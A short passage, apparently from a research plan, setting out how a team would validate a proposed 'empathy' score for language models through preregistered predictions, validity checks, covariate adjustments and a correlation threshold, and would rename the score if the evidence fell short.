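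Before collecting data, the team would publish the network's predictions and the size of the correlation it expects for each. It would also check that trained raters' scores for understanding match users' reports of what they felt, and that scores for the same component from different methods correlate more strongly than scores for different components from the same method. In the conversations where users ask only for information, adding a paragraph of sympathy shouldn't raise either score. The team would publish a combined score only if a general factor accounted for most of its variation, and would otherwise report the two components separately.

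The score's name would depend only on whether the average of its two components predicts how understood a new group of users feels. The team would fix equal weights for the components in advance and adjust for general ability, length, politeness and unwarranted endorsement. With 50 models and four adjustments, the remaining correlation would have to be at least about .29 for its 95% confidence interval to exclude zero. Models from the same developer resemble one another, so the real threshold would be somewhat higher.

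If the correlation fell short or the result were inconclusive, the team would withdraw the name "empathy", because the burden of proof is on whoever makes the claim. If the scores for understanding still matched users' reports of their feelings, the team could publish them as "emotion identification", and the scores for concern as "warm wording".
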